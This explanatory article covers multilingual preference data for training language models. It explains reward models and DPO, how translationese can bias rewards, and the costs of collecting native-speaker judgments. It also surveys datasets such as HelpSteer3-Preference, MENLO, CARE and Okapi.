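# Multilingual preference data: why it is scarce, and what translating it from English does to the reward

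## Preference data, reward models and translated text

Multilingual preference data record, in more than one language, which of two answers to a prompt a person or a model judged better. Developers use these data late in training, once a language model can follow instructions, to push it towards answers people like. Most of the data are in English. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, call high-quality preference data "virtually non-existent" in many languages. Developers training a model in one of those languages therefore often translate English data, or translate the model's answers into English before scoring them. Either way, translation leaves traces in the text, and these can affect the score the model is trained to raise.

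Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text, labelled data or model support, however many people speak it. Pashto has some 45 to 55 million speakers but scores 1 on Microsoft's linguistic diversity index, which runs from 0 to 5 (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*). Greek, with far fewer speakers, scores 3, ahead of nearly 95% of the world's languages.

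### From a preference pair to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label that marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. For example, if the prompt asks how to sleep better, an annotator might choose an answer that suggests a fixed waking time and no coffee after lunch over one that rambles. This format is appealing largely because the annotator does not have to grade either answer or write a better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

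Training needs a number for each answer, though, and the label gives only a winner. The usual bridge is a reward model. It is typically a copy of the language model with an extra final layer, so that it outputs a single score r for an answer where the original would output the next word. The Bradley-Terry model then connects scores to labels, by turning the difference between two rewards into a probability:

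P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(A) minus r(B). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. To fit the reward model, developers score both answers in a pair with it, use the formula to compute the probability of the annotator's actual choice, and adjust the model's weights to raise that probability (formally, they minimize the average of −log P over all pairs). Pairs that the model puts in the wrong order change the weights much more than pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin, which have almost no effect.

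Only the difference between the rewards enters the formula, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Rafailov and colleagues show more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. No number of preference pairs can tell such functions apart, which determines what a reward model can learn from translated pairs.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the fitted reward model to train a language model. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, had them rank model outputs, fitted a reward model on rankings for some 33,000 prompts, and then trained the language model to get higher rewards. Researchers call the language model the policy during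 this training. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what it was fitted on. The InstructGPT prompts were mostly English, but the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages. This was an early sign of cross-lingual transfer, in which training in one language improves performance in another.

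Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the model before training. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but the reward is implicit, calculated from how much likelier an answer became during training. Since DPO requires no new answers from the policy, a developer can use existing pairs, and Rafailov and colleagues expect people to reuse public datasets this way. For a developer working in Greek or Pashto, the available public datasets are mostly in English, so the obvious next step is to machine-translate them.

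RLHF and DPO are now one part of a longer training process. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) lists preference tuning alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format of question and answer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works in domains such as mathematics where a program can check the result. A program can check a sum in any language, but preference tuning covers what programs can't check. Lambert describes it as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Style is also what translation most reliably changes, even when it gets the content right. Many developers also replace the human annotator with a judge model, a language model that compares or grades answers in words, so a model may be judging the style instead of a person.

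### Translationese

Translationese is the wording and structure that mark a text as translated, even when it is correct. *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* (2026) defines it statistically, as systematic deviation from the patterns of comparable texts originally written in the language. In *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026) repeat a classic example from the Swedish linguist Martin Gellerstam. English speakers say "a silly thing happened", while Swedish speakers prefer *något fånigt hände* ("something silly happened"). A translator who keeps the English noun writes *en fånig sak hände*, which a Swede understands easily but would be less likely to write.

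The evidence of translation is in word frequencies rather than in any single sentence, and human translators leave it too. *Translationese and Its Dialects* (Koppel and Ordan, 2011) compared speeches given in English in the European Parliament with speeches translated into English from five other languages. "Therefore" was more frequent in the translations (0.287%, against 0.153% in the original English), and "he" was less frequent (0.115%, against 0.286%). A classifier using only the frequencies of 300 function words (words like "the", "of" and "therefore") told translations from originals with 96.7% accuracy. The passages were roughly 2,000 words long, longer than most chatbot answers, so this accuracy does not apply to a single answer. But a reward model is trained on thousands of answers, and training tends to pick up a faint regularity across that many.

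Koppel and Ordan also found that much of the trace translation leaves depends on the source language. Classifiers trained on translations from one language did worse on translations from another, and where Finnish was on one side of the comparison, accuracy was mostly near 60%. Preference data come overwhelmingly from English, which ought to make the trace in translated preference data more uniform than in a collection translated from several languages, and so easier for a model to pick up.

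People are much worse than classifiers at recognizing translated text. In Tirkkonen-Condit's *Translationese*, subjects could not readily identify translations and seemed to judge by how often a text used expressions peculiar to the target language. So an annotator may not notice that one of two answers is a translation, while a reward model trained on the annotator's labels could detect it from statistical patterns in the text.

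Text that was never translated can carry the same marks. Valentini and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish human originals from human translations, then applied them to text that models had written directly in each language. The German classifier flagged 60.2% of the passages from Gemini 2.0 Flash as translated and 37.6% of those from Llama 3.3 70B, two models since superseded. Some of this may reflect machine-written prose in general, since the English classifier also flagged some English output. On a more carefully filtered corpus, however, that English effect nearly vanished, while the German share remained 18 to 26 points above the English. Valentini and colleagues leave open whether such models work through English internally or reproduce patterns from translated text in their training data. The Greek and Pashto output looked less translated than the German and Spanish, perhaps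 because less translated text exists in those languages for models to learn from. In preference data, "in-language" can therefore mean text by a native writer or text that a model generated directly in the language, and the model's text is not a clean baseline.

Kunz and colleagues say that translationese is not in general a sign of poor translation, but their dataset also contains many outright errors. OPUS-MT, a small specialized translation system, turned "this dope watch" into Swedish for "this drug watch". GPT-5 did better on the same 600 film-subtitle lines, which were a hard sample because the annotator had picked lines that OPUS-MT translated badly. Annotators found GPT-5's version as acceptable as the human one in about 40% of cases and better in another 6%. A newer translator can evidently reduce errors, but it probably does not remove the fainter statistical trace of translation,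 since Valentini and colleagues' classifiers still flagged most passages that Gemini and Llama had translated.

### Where translation enters

In the simplest arrangement, a developer machine-translates an English prompt and both answers, then keeps the original label. No one who reads the target language checks the result. The label is right only if the better answer in English is still better after translation. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) state a version of this assumption, that good English outputs remain good in Spanish, and consider it easy to accept except on matters that depend on culture. It does seem easy to accept on average, but translation could still change which answer is better in a particular pair.

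In other preference pairs, only one answer is a translation. This happens when a developer compares an answer that a multilingual model generated directly in the target language with a machine translation of an English-centred model's answer. Dang and colleagues built their pairs this way to steer their model away from translationese. The risk is that the label records which answer was translated.

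Translation can also affect the scorer, meaning the reward model or judge model that grades the policy's answers. Developers may train the scorer on translated preference pairs, an approach Wu and colleagues call "translate-train", and then use it to grade untranslated answers. Or they may keep an English scorer and translate each answer into English before scoring it. The scorer then grades the translation, so a clumsy Pashto sentence that becomes smooth English can earn a higher reward than a Pashto speaker would give it.

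### An illustration with numbers

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between these arrangements. The reward of an answer is its quality q, plus a fixed amount b if the answer is a translation. The term b represents the reward model's response to translationese itself. It could be negative if annotators find translated wording stiff. It could also be positive, because the smaller language models that Kunz and colleagues tested often assigned higher probability to the translated-sounding Swedish than to the idiomatic alternative, and a reward model built on such a model might inherit that tendency.

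Let both answers be translations. Then

r(A) − r(B) = (q(A) + b) − (q(B) + b) = q(A) − q(B)

and b has cancelled. A reward model with b = −5 fits the pairs exactly as well as one with b = +5. The labels contain no information about whether translated wording is good or bad, so b takes whatever value the starting weights or other data happen to give it. That is harmless while the reward model compares only translations. It stops being harmless during RLHF, when the policy writes several answers to a prompt, some more translated-sounding than others, and b helps decide which of them earn more.

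When developers using DPO lack the model that wrote the answers, Rafailov and colleagues have them first train the policy to imitate only the chosen answers. If those answers are translations, the policy also learns translationese in this step, with no rejected answers to offset it.

Now let A be an in-language answer and B a translation. The difference becomes q(A) − q(B) − b, and b no longer cancels. Suppose A wins nine pairs out of ten. If the reward model sets b to −2.2 and treats all answers as equal in quality, A leads by 2.2, and the logistic function converts that lead to a 90% chance of winning. So b can account for the labels by itself. This reward model would pick the right answer in nine out of ten new pairs built the same way, which might satisfy a developer, but it could not rank two in-language answers. A real reward model would also learn something about quality, but the pairs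 put little pressure on it to do so. The pairs also cannot show whether the translated answers lost because they were translations or because a weaker model wrote them. To separate the two, a developer needs pairs where translation and quality vary independently, including some that the translated answer wins.

The discussion so far has assumed that translation affects all answers equally, but it may damage some more than others. Suppose answer A is slightly better than answer B in English, and the annotator chose A. A is lively and full of slang, while B is plain, and the translator handles B much better.

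| | Answer A (chosen) | Answer B (rejected) | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality in English | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Lost in translation | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Quality after translation | 1.0 | 1.3 | −0.3 |

Subtracting a damage gap of 0.8 from the quality gap of 0.5 gives −0.3. B is now the better answer, but the label still marks A as chosen. Because both answers are translations, b cancels as before, so even a reward model with no bias for or against translationese is trained to give the more damaged text the higher reward. The same arithmetic applies when an English scorer is used on translated answers. With the same damage gap, translation would reverse a true gap of 0.5 between two in-language answers, and a flawless scorer would then reward the wrong one.

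If A had led by 2.0 in English, the same damage would have left it ahead by 1.2, so reversals concentrate among close pairs. Annotators also disagree more often on close pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they choose B 38% of the time at a gap of 0.5. A reversed label therefore looks like ordinary disagreement, and identifying it requires reading the translated answers and comparing them again. Collecting more pairs averages out the annotators' random disagreement but not the translation errors, because a translator that garbles slang will also garble it in the additional pairs.

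## What it takes to collect human preferences in many languages

A developer can avoid translation errors by asking speakers of a language to compare answers written in that language. Few developers have published data collected this way. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compare nine general-purpose preference datasets released between April 2022 and March 2025. Only two, their own and the volunteer project OpenAssistant, include languages other than English. Wang and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker NVIDIA, describe their procedure in enough detail to show where the time and money go.

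### How NVIDIA collected 8,063 pairs

The multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of about 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered by April 2023. Wang and colleagues sampled prompts roughly in proportion to each language's share of the collection. For each prompt, two models from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer directly in the prompt's language. The models were popular in August 2024 and had terms that allowed commercial use of their output. They ranged from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to a Nemotron model with 340 billion.

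Many prompts came from the middle of a conversation. Wang and colleagues didn't want any ChatGPT text in the dataset, so they had their own models rewrite the earlier replies. A user's follow-up question may then refer to a reply that no longer exists. The team read about a hundred of these conversations and judged the problem rare.

A company called Translated recruited the annotators for the multilingual pairs and required them to be fluent in the language. Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, handled the English pairs. Three to five annotators judged each pair independently. They chose from six options, running from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better" with no option for a tie, or they marked neither answer as valid. They also explained their choice in one or two sentences, in English. They could look up facts with a search engine but could not use a language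 model.

Wang and colleagues told annotators to rank answers mainly by overall helpfulness, then by correctness, then by clarity. Annotators could tick a box for awkward phrasing under clarity, but small grammatical errors mattered only when two answers seemed otherwise equal. They were also told to assume that the user was fluent in English, so an English reply to a Chinese prompt lost two points on the five-point clarity scale, while a Japanese reply lost four. These priorities are sensible for a helpful assistant, but they mean that a correct answer in stilted Korean should beat a natural one with a factual mistake. A reward model may therefore learn little about translationese from native speakers' labels.

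Wang and colleagues then filtered the pairs, deleting any pair for which even one annotator had marked neither answer as valid. From the remaining ratings they kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to +3. They averaged the three ratings and rounded the result. Ratings of +1, +1 and −1 average to a third, which rounds to zero, so a pair can end up as a tie even though no annotator called it one. They kept ties in the published dataset but left them out when training reward models.

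This procedure yielded 8,063 multilingual pairs, out of the dataset's 40,476, in 13 widely used languages. Chinese accounts for 30.2% of the multilingual pairs, or about 2,430. Korean, French and Spanish have around 10% each, and Indonesian has the smallest share at 2.1%, or about 170 pairs. The 13 languages do not include Arabic, Hindi or any African language.

Agreement among annotators was high. Weighted Cohen's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, was 0.857 for the multilingual pairs and about 0.895 for the English ones, though the filtering inflates both figures. The two sets differ more in the strength of the preferences. English ratings cluster around "better", while multilingual ratings cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Translated's annotators may have hedged more than Scale AI's. Or the multilingual prompts may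 have been too easy to reveal differences between the models, because people who used ChatGPT in other languages before April 2023 had learned to expect little and asked for simple things. If the second explanation is right, the dataset still reflects how badly the models of 2023 served those users.

The pairs were still useful. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the multilingual pairs and another on four times as many English pairs. They tested both on RM-Bench, an English benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores a correct answer above one with a planted error. The multilingual model scored 82.4% and the English model 79.9%. The multilingual model's lead came from hard items, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the right one. It scored 80.0% on these, against 71.1% for the English model. The English model did better on easy items.

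The ranking reversed when the reward models were used for RLHF. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, when trained with the English reward model, but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one. Both tests are essentially in English, so they don't measure how well either reward model would score an answer in Korean.

### Other collections

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) covers many more languages, with fewer pairs in each. It has 6,423 pairs in 47 language varieties, or about 137 per variety. European and South American Spanish count as separate varieties, for example, as do several kinds of English. Setting aside 1,766 pairs for testing left about 99 per variety for training.

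The MENLO prompts began as English templates with slots for details such as a country or a holiday. One template asks what a guest might help a host family prepare for a local celebration, and what the tasks symbolize. Native speakers from the region translated the templates and filled the slots with local details. The prompts are thus careful translations, but the models wrote their answers directly in each language. At least three annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 on one of four qualities. One of these is fluency, which Whitehouse and colleagues define by comparison with an expert native speaker. The fluency scores are more directly relevant to translationese than anything in HelpSteer3-Preference.

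More than 200 million people speak Indonesian, and the largest of these collections in the language comes from a small academic team. *INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) has 4,099 pairs, about 24 times as many Indonesian pairs as HelpSteer3-Preference. People wrote the prompts and labels, and five language models wrote the answers, though Wiyono and colleagues call the dataset fully human-authored.

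Wiyono and colleagues got so many pairs by showing annotators five answers per prompt. Five answers form ten possible pairs, so 522 prompts can produce up to 5,220. The missing pairs are presumably ones that annotators couldn't separate. This is an easy way to get more pairs, but the pairs overlap heavily, and a reward model is still trained on only 522 different requests. Wiyono and colleagues also warn that they had few annotators, from a narrow part of Indonesian society.

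Large preference datasets are possible when a company pays for them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. That is about 29 times the size of the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference, though the total includes comparisons from the United States. But all five countries have very large populations of internet users, and the dataset has no comparisons in most of the world's languages.

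Zhang and colleagues also found that models' answers vary less than people's values, a problem that hiring more annotators would not solve. They surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries about answers to everyday prompts, and compared the results with what 21 language models write. People in every country disagreed a good deal about values, for example about whether an answer to someone in grief should draw on faith. The models mostly gave secular answers that stress individual choice. In 60% to 80% of the sets of four answers sampled from a model, no answer leaned towards traditional values, or towards economic and physical security.

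Annotators can only choose among the answers they are shown. To widen the choice, Zhang and colleagues asked one model for four answers at once and told it to make them represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Anyone collecting preferences in a new language can run into the same problem, because a pair of fluent answers can still leave out what its speakers would have chosen.

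Volunteers are another source of labels. For OpenAssistant, released in 2023, volunteers wrote the prompts and answers as well as ranking them, so the dataset contains text that people wrote in each language, which the newer datasets mostly lack. However, most of it is in English and Spanish, and Wang and colleagues consider its quality controls weak. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that 77% of the data were in English and 5% in Chinese, with languages such as Russian, German and Japanese below 2% each. Those shares are more than two years old and have probably shifted, but a site that depends on visitors still gets its data in the languages of people who already find chatbots worth using.

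| Dataset | Size | Coverage | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference (multilingual part) | 8,063 pairs | 13 languages, about 170 to 2,430 pairs each | Models, in the language |
| MENLO | 6,423 pairs | 47 varieties, about 137 pairs each | Models, in the language |
| IndoPref | 4,099 pairs from 522 prompts | Indonesian | Models, in the language |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 5 countries | Models |

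Developers who want broad coverage soon run out of human preference data. For *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 3 million examples in 125 languages to train judge models. Only two of their sources, Arena votes and HelpSteer3-Preference, were human preference data. The rest consisted of exam questions, mathematics, code and safety data. When they cut the collection to 100,000 examples, they kept every example from those two sources that had passed their quality filters, because there were so few.

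### Why each new language costs more

A developer can double its English preference pairs using the same annotators, instructions and pool of prompts, but adding a language means building most of these again, usually under worse conditions.

The obvious difficulty is finding annotators for each language. Wang and colleagues drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries for the whole dataset, but a Polish speaker cannot rate Vietnamese. Their annotators also had to write English well because they gave their reasons in English, and this shrinks the pool most in places where few people learn the language. The English reasons do let a team at NVIDIA check work in languages it can't read. Whitehouse and colleagues were stricter about regional varieties and would not accept a Spanish speaker from Madrid for a South American one. They report a total of 1,934 annotators across the four qualities,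 or about 41 per variety, though some people may be counted more than once.

Quality control adds work in every language. Whitehouse and colleagues tested candidates before hiring them and trained one or two experts per language, who gave the other annotators feedback and supplied reference ratings. For 47 varieties, that means 47 to 94 experts. This has to be done whether a language ends up with 100 pairs or 10,000, so the work per pair is greatest in the small collections that low-resource languages tend to get.

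Prompts from real users are scarce too. Wang and colleagues used WildChat, a newer collection of a million conversations, for their general English prompts, but relied on the smaller and older ShareGPT for the other languages. Prompts that native speakers write on request only partly make up for the shortage. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) searched the Aya dataset, a large collection of instructions and answers by native speakers, for questions about local culture. Of 14,210 Arabic examples, 457 qualified, about 3%. Many of the others were questions that people anywhere could have asked, such as how many hearts an octopus has.

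The last obstacle is the quality of the models' answers. Choosing between two bad answers teaches nothing, and under Wang and colleagues' rules, one vote of "neither response is valid" removes the pair. Suppose four annotators rate each pair, and each has a 10% chance of casting that vote, independently of the others. About 66% of pairs survive (0.9⁴). If weaker models raise the chance to 30%, only 24% survive, and the developer pays for about four pairs to keep one. This problem has probably shrunk for mid-sized languages since August 2024, because newer models write them better. It's less clear whether it has shrunk for languages with very little training text.

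These problems make one another worse. A model that answers badly in Pashto attracts few Pashto users, so developers see few Pashto prompts and have little Pashto data to train the next model on.

### What it might cost

Pay rates are harder to find than counts. Wang and colleagues publish no price per pair or hourly rate for any language. They report that Translated's annotators earn at least their local minimum wage, and that Scale AI sets pay according to the project, the skills required and the regional cost of living. Guo and colleagues paid their Chinese and Arabic annotators, who were university students, $18 an hour. That single rate, from a project run from an American university, doesn't show what a Pashto or Indonesian speaker would earn on a commercial platform.

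It is enough for a rough calculation, provided the assumptions are explicit:

- Every annotator earns $18 an hour, whatever the language.
- Four people rate each pair and take 20 minutes each. In the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference, an annotator had on average some 4,400 characters to read, then facts to check and reasons to write.
- Filters and ties remove 20% of the pairs.
- Each language needs 200 hours of preparation for guidelines, screening tests and checks, also at $18 an hour.

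The $18 hourly rate comes from a published source, but the other inputs are guesses. On these figures, rating one pair costs 4 × ⅓ × $18 = $24, and dividing by 0.8 gives $30 per usable pair. Preparation adds 200 hours × $18 = $3,600 per language.

| | 137 usable pairs per language | 5,000 usable pairs per language |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | $4,110 | $150,000 |
| Preparation | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Total for one language | $7,710 | $153,600 |
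| Cost per usable pair | $56 | $31 |
| Total for 47 languages | about $362,000 | about $7.2 million |

The totals depend heavily on the assumptions. If each rating took ten minutes instead of twenty, rating would cost half as much. If filters removed half the pairs instead of a fifth, each usable pair would cost $48 before preparation. The calculation leaves out the labelling company's fee, the software and the staff who manage the project, so a real invoice would be higher at the same wage. In many countries, though, the wage would be well below $18.

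On these assumptions, a well-funded research group could afford a collection on MENLO's scale. Collecting enough data to train a separate reward model in each of 47 languages would take a large company's budget. InstructGPT's reward model used rankings for some 33,000 prompts. At $30 a pair, collecting one pair per prompt would cost about $1 million in a single language. A developer who translates English pairs pays only to run a translator over a few thousand characters per pair, and reuses the English labels at no cost.

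### Whether native speakers' preferences are worth the money

Guo and colleagues tested whether a modest number of native speakers' judgments can improve a model's answers to questions about the speakers' own culture. For their dataset, CARE, they gathered 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. One is whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film starts or when the trailers do. Most of the questions came from existing collections by native speakers. Because those had little on manners and everyday habits, the researchers asked students living abroad to write 646 more, prompted by what had surprised them about life in another country. Guo and colleagues also translated 171 questions by hand from English sources.

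Nine language models answered each question. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators then rated the answers from 1 to 10 for how well they fitted the culture. The highest-rated answer to each question became the chosen answer in a preference pair, and the lowest-rated became the rejected one. Nine other annotators rated samples of 75 questions each, and their ratings agreed closely with the originals.

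Guo and colleagues used DPO to train four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, then tested them on 150 held-out questions per culture. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a human reference answer, and its scores correlated at 0.93 with those of native annotators.

For comparison, Guo and colleagues also trained the same models on translations of two English preference datasets, UltraFeedback and OpenOrca, whose original labels came from models. They also used untranslated Chinese and Japanese pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference. The table shows their published scores, averaged over the four models, and the change from before training.

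| Preference pairs used for DPO | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | +0.45 | +0.48 | +0.22 |
| UltraFeedback, translated | +0.34 | +0.08 | not tested |
| OpenOrca, translated | +0.15 | −0.17 | −0.21 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, not translated | not tested | −0.25 | −0.04 |

CARE did best on average in every language, and in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The largest gain was for Llama 3.1 8B in Chinese, from 3.78 to 4.89. Guo and colleagues stress that the general datasets were 3 to 17 times larger, but this is true only of the translated sets in Arabic and Japanese. In Chinese, the translated sets were only slightly larger than CARE's 1,513 training questions, and HelpSteer3-Preference supplied fewer pairs than CARE in both languages where they were compared.

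The table doesn't show that translation makes preference data less useful. In Arabic, translated UltraFeedback produced about three quarters of CARE's gain, and with Llama it did very slightly better than CARE (3.880 against 3.867). In Chinese it beat HelpSteer3-Preference, which has untranslated answers labeled by fluent speakers. Unlike the pairs in the other two datasets, CARE's are about culture, like the test questions. Its training questions also came from the same pool as the test questions, which gives it a further advantage. To isolate the effect of translation, Guo and colleagues would have needed to compare the same cultural pairs in their original form and after translation into English and back.

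Some of the benefit carries over to questions from other sources. Guo and colleagues tested the CARE-trained models on two outside benchmarks of cultural and regional knowledge, written in the native languages, and most of the models improved, except on the Arabic part of one benchmark. In a separate experiment with Llama, they kept the number of pairs fixed and varied the cultures. Training only on pairs about foreign cultures made answers about the local culture worse, while a mixture of local and foreign pairs worked better than local pairs alone.

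It also matters whose preferences are collected. Guo and colleagues left out sensitive and controversial topics because they wanted questions on which a culture broadly agrees. This makes the ratings easier to reproduce, and it partly explains why two annotators could stand in for all Chinese speakers. Zhang and colleagues surveyed different countries, but found that people within each one differed widely in the values they wanted an answer to express. A small panel is probably good enough to establish whether *laowai*, a Chinese word for foreigners, is rude, but it would be a poor guide to how a chatbot should discuss religion.

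Preference pairs also can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Mistral 7B started at 2.34 on the Japanese questions and reached only 2.35 after training on CARE. Guo and colleagues then tried Swallow, a family of models that other researchers had made by training Llama, Gemma and Mistral further on Japanese text. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the extra Japanese text raised the score from 2.63 to 5.69, and training on CARE then raised it to 6.01.

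## Okapi and the translation of English preference data

*Okapi* (Lai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first attempts to bring RLHF to many languages. It trained models for 26 languages besides English, from German and Chinese to Nepali and Kannada. Seven of the 26 each account for less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers use as training text. *Okapi* used no human annotators. ChatGPT did the translation, as well as the ranking that contractors had done by hand for InstructGPT.

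### How Okapi used translation

Lai and colleagues started from instructions, not preference pairs. They took 52,000 English instructions with answers from Alpaca, a dataset that an OpenAI model had generated from 175 human-written examples. They then added 30 examples of their own to the 175 and used the same method to generate 106,000 more instructions with answers. ChatGPT translated all 158,000 instructions and their answers into each language. They prompted it to write naturally for native speakers and, where an example contained code, to translate only the comments.

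Besides translating the instructions, Lai and colleagues had ChatGPT translate the English answers, because they worried that its factual errors and faulty mathematics would get worse if it answered directly in other languages. Bactrian-X, another project from 2023, translated only the instructions and had ChatGPT answer in each language. Translating the answers may well have made them more accurate, but it also meant that every answer the Okapi models learned to imitate was a translation.

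To produce preference data and train on them, they went through the same steps for each language:

1. They trained a base model to imitate the 52,000 translated Alpaca answers.
2. That model wrote four answers to each of 42,000 other translated instructions, directly in the target language.
3. ChatGPT translated each instruction and its four answers into English.
4. In the same conversation, ChatGPT ranked the four English versions from best to worst by correctness, coherence and naturalness.
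5. Lai and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of the ranked answers, then used it for reinforcement learning on the remaining 64,000 instructions.

Dang and colleagues cite Okapi as an example of preference data translated from English. This is accurate for the instructions, but the answers were translated from the target language into English, and only so that ChatGPT could rank them.

Ranking answers by their English translations can hide clumsy wording in the originals, as with any English scorer. ChatGPT may have taken some account of the original answers, which were earlier in the conversation, but its instructions were to rank the translations. Translation is less likely to hide factual errors, such as wrong dates, because they carry over into English.

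### What the results showed

Lai and colleagues tested their models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, which ChatGPT had also translated: ARC (school science), HellaSwag (common sense) and MMLU (academic and professional subjects). The table gives average accuracy in percent, over 26 languages for BLOOM and 14 for LLaMA. Both are open models with 7 billion parameters. "Imitation" means training on all 158,000 translated answers, with no reward model.

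| Base model and test | Before training | Imitation | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, ARC | 28.2 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| BLOOM, HellaSwag | 36.8 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
| BLOOM, MMLU | 27.1 | 26.6 | 26.9 |
| LLaMA, ARC | 33.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |
| LLaMA, HellaSwag | 46.4 | 47.1 | 49.6 |
| LLaMA, MMLU | 29.8 | 30.1 | 30.8 |

RLHF did better than imitation every time, by 1.6 to 2.5 points on ARC and HellaSwag and by less than a point on MMLU. The gains were small and the scores remained low. Questions on these tests generally have four options, so guessing earns about 25%. In the seven low-resource languages, BLOOM averaged 25.1% on ARC before training and 25.6% after RLHF, both hard to distinguish from guessing.

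It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the reward model. The imitation models were trained on 158,000 translated answers, while the RLHF models were trained on only 52,000 before reinforcement learning. Training on fewer translations might have helped by itself. Lai and colleagues don't report scores for the 52,000-answer models before reinforcement learning, which would have settled this.

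A larger gap is that nobody read what the models wrote. Multiple-choice tests don't measure prose quality, so a model could choose the right option in Telugu and still write stilted Telugu. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their generated and translated data may contain noise and recommend human-written data for future work.

### Why Okapi's later defeat doesn't settle the matter

Multilingual models without preference training soon overtook Okapi. One was Aya, which covers 101 languages. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that Aya scored 25.1% higher than Okapi on the translated MMLU. Aya's developers had expected Okapi to be a strong competitor because it had a separate preference-trained model for each language. Okapi was also given 25 worked examples per prompt, compared with five for Aya.

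Dang and colleagues hypothesize that translation artifacts held back earlier projects such as Okapi. The comparison with Aya gives this little support, because Aya has 13 billion parameters to Okapi's 7 billion and started from a different base model, mT5, which was trained on text in 101 languages. Translated text also made up 70% of Aya's own training mix.

Aya's developers chose that mix after trying others. When a model judged the answers, a model trained on this translation-heavy mix won 47% of comparisons, and one trained mainly on templates (fixed wordings that turn existing datasets into instructions) won 31%. The developers credit the open-ended material they picked for translation, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of translated wording itself. But a model trained largely on translations did beat Okapi, so translation is unlikely to be the main reason for Okapi's weakness.

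Translation could still harm preference pairs more than it harms examples for imitation, but testing that would require a comparison with the same base model and prompts, which neither Okapi nor Aya provides.

### How developers translate preference data now

*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) still uses Okapi's data, taking 12,000 samples per language for DPO and 16,000 for reward modelling. The 2023 version of ChatGPT ranked the responses in those samples, and current models would be better judges.

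Old data has stayed in use partly because later researchers did not release theirs. *CAPO* (2025) lists four studies that built multilingual preference datasets, including the one by Dang and colleagues, and notes that none had released its data. The *CAPO* researchers instead used sentences that a machine had translated from English and a person had then corrected. They treated the corrected version as the chosen answer and the raw machine output as the rejected one. This is a clever way to get human judgments of translated wording for free, but the dataset had only 100 examples for each of eight target languages. The prompts were all sentences to translate, so the pairs don't cover anything else people ask a chatbot to do.

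Developers who want preference data on ordinary chatbot requests usually translate a whole English dataset. UltraFeedback is a common choice, and Guo and colleagues translated it and one other set for comparison with CARE. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes how UltraFeedback was built. Several models wrote four answers to each of 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 scored the answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The widely used paired version takes the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and picks the rejected answer at random from the other three.

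*Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes the procedure at a larger scale for a Hebrew model. The developers started with nearly 300,000 mostly English preference pairs assembled for the Tülu 3 models, kept only the English pairs, and sampled 150,000 of them. They translated the sample into Hebrew with their own 24-billion-parameter base model and kept the original preference labels. For DPO, they mixed Hebrew and English pairs in equal parts.

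Translated pairs didn't cover every problem with the Hebrew model. In testing, the developers noticed that when a web search returned a long result in another language, the model would continue in that language instead of the user's. An English dataset is unlikely to contain many examples of this mistake. The developers added pairs with artificial bad answers, which brought the dataset to 260,000 examples.

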